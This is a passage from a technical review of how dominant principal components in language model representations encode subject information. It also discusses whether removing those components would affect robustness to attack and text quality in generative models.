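Dominant components might hold more than frequency and attention constants. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) passed abstracts of scientific papers through 11 decoder models, from GPT-2 to the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3, and recorded the hidden representations from which each model would begin to generate text. Fewer than 10% of the principal components often accounted for at least 90% of the variance among abstracts on one subject. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, that is at most about 400 components.

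They also tested whether a flat boundary could perfectly separate the abstracts in each of the 15 possible pairs of six subjects. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, all 15 pairs were separable, including closely related fields such as computer science and electrical engineering. In the smallest GPT-2, none were, although the boundaries still classified about 97% of abstracts correctly. Part of this difference arises because Llama's representations have more dimensions, which makes perfect separation easier.

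Saglam and colleagues suggest that the leading components indicate the broad subject, such as physics, and that the weaker ones hold details, such as fluid dynamics. If so, removing the strongest component could deprive a model of information about a text's subject. The evidence for this division is indirect. The researchers computed the components separately for each subject, and variation among physics abstracts can't show which direction distinguishes physics from biology. They also didn't remove any components to see what information the models lost.

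Even if the top component contains the subject, hundreds of others remain, and some may contain the same information, as they did in fine-tuned BERT. A direct test would remove the leading components, measure how well a new classifier could still recover the subject, and check whether the model's continuations stayed on topic.

### Attacks and text quality in the same model

None of these studies measured both robustness to attack and text quality after removing dominant components from a generative model of current size. The deletion experiments measured capability but not robustness to attack. Abouzaid and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B with dominant components removed, but they scored its answers on fact-checking and question-answering tasks, not the quality of its writing.

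PuRe would also need changes before a generative language model could use it. If the removed direction were computed from the complete text during training, it would leak information about the tokens the model is supposed to predict.

Recomputing the direction from only the tokens so far would avoid the leak from later tokens but cause problems at the start of a text. With a single token, the top direction is that token's own vector, and removing it leaves zero. With two token vectors of equal length at an acute angle, removal leaves each token with only half the difference between the vectors, with opposite signs for the two tokens. Corpus-level removal avoids both problems because its direction is fixed in advance. It would still remove whatever the last layer stores along that direction, including any preference for common words, so the model would need further training to store that information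 elsewhere.
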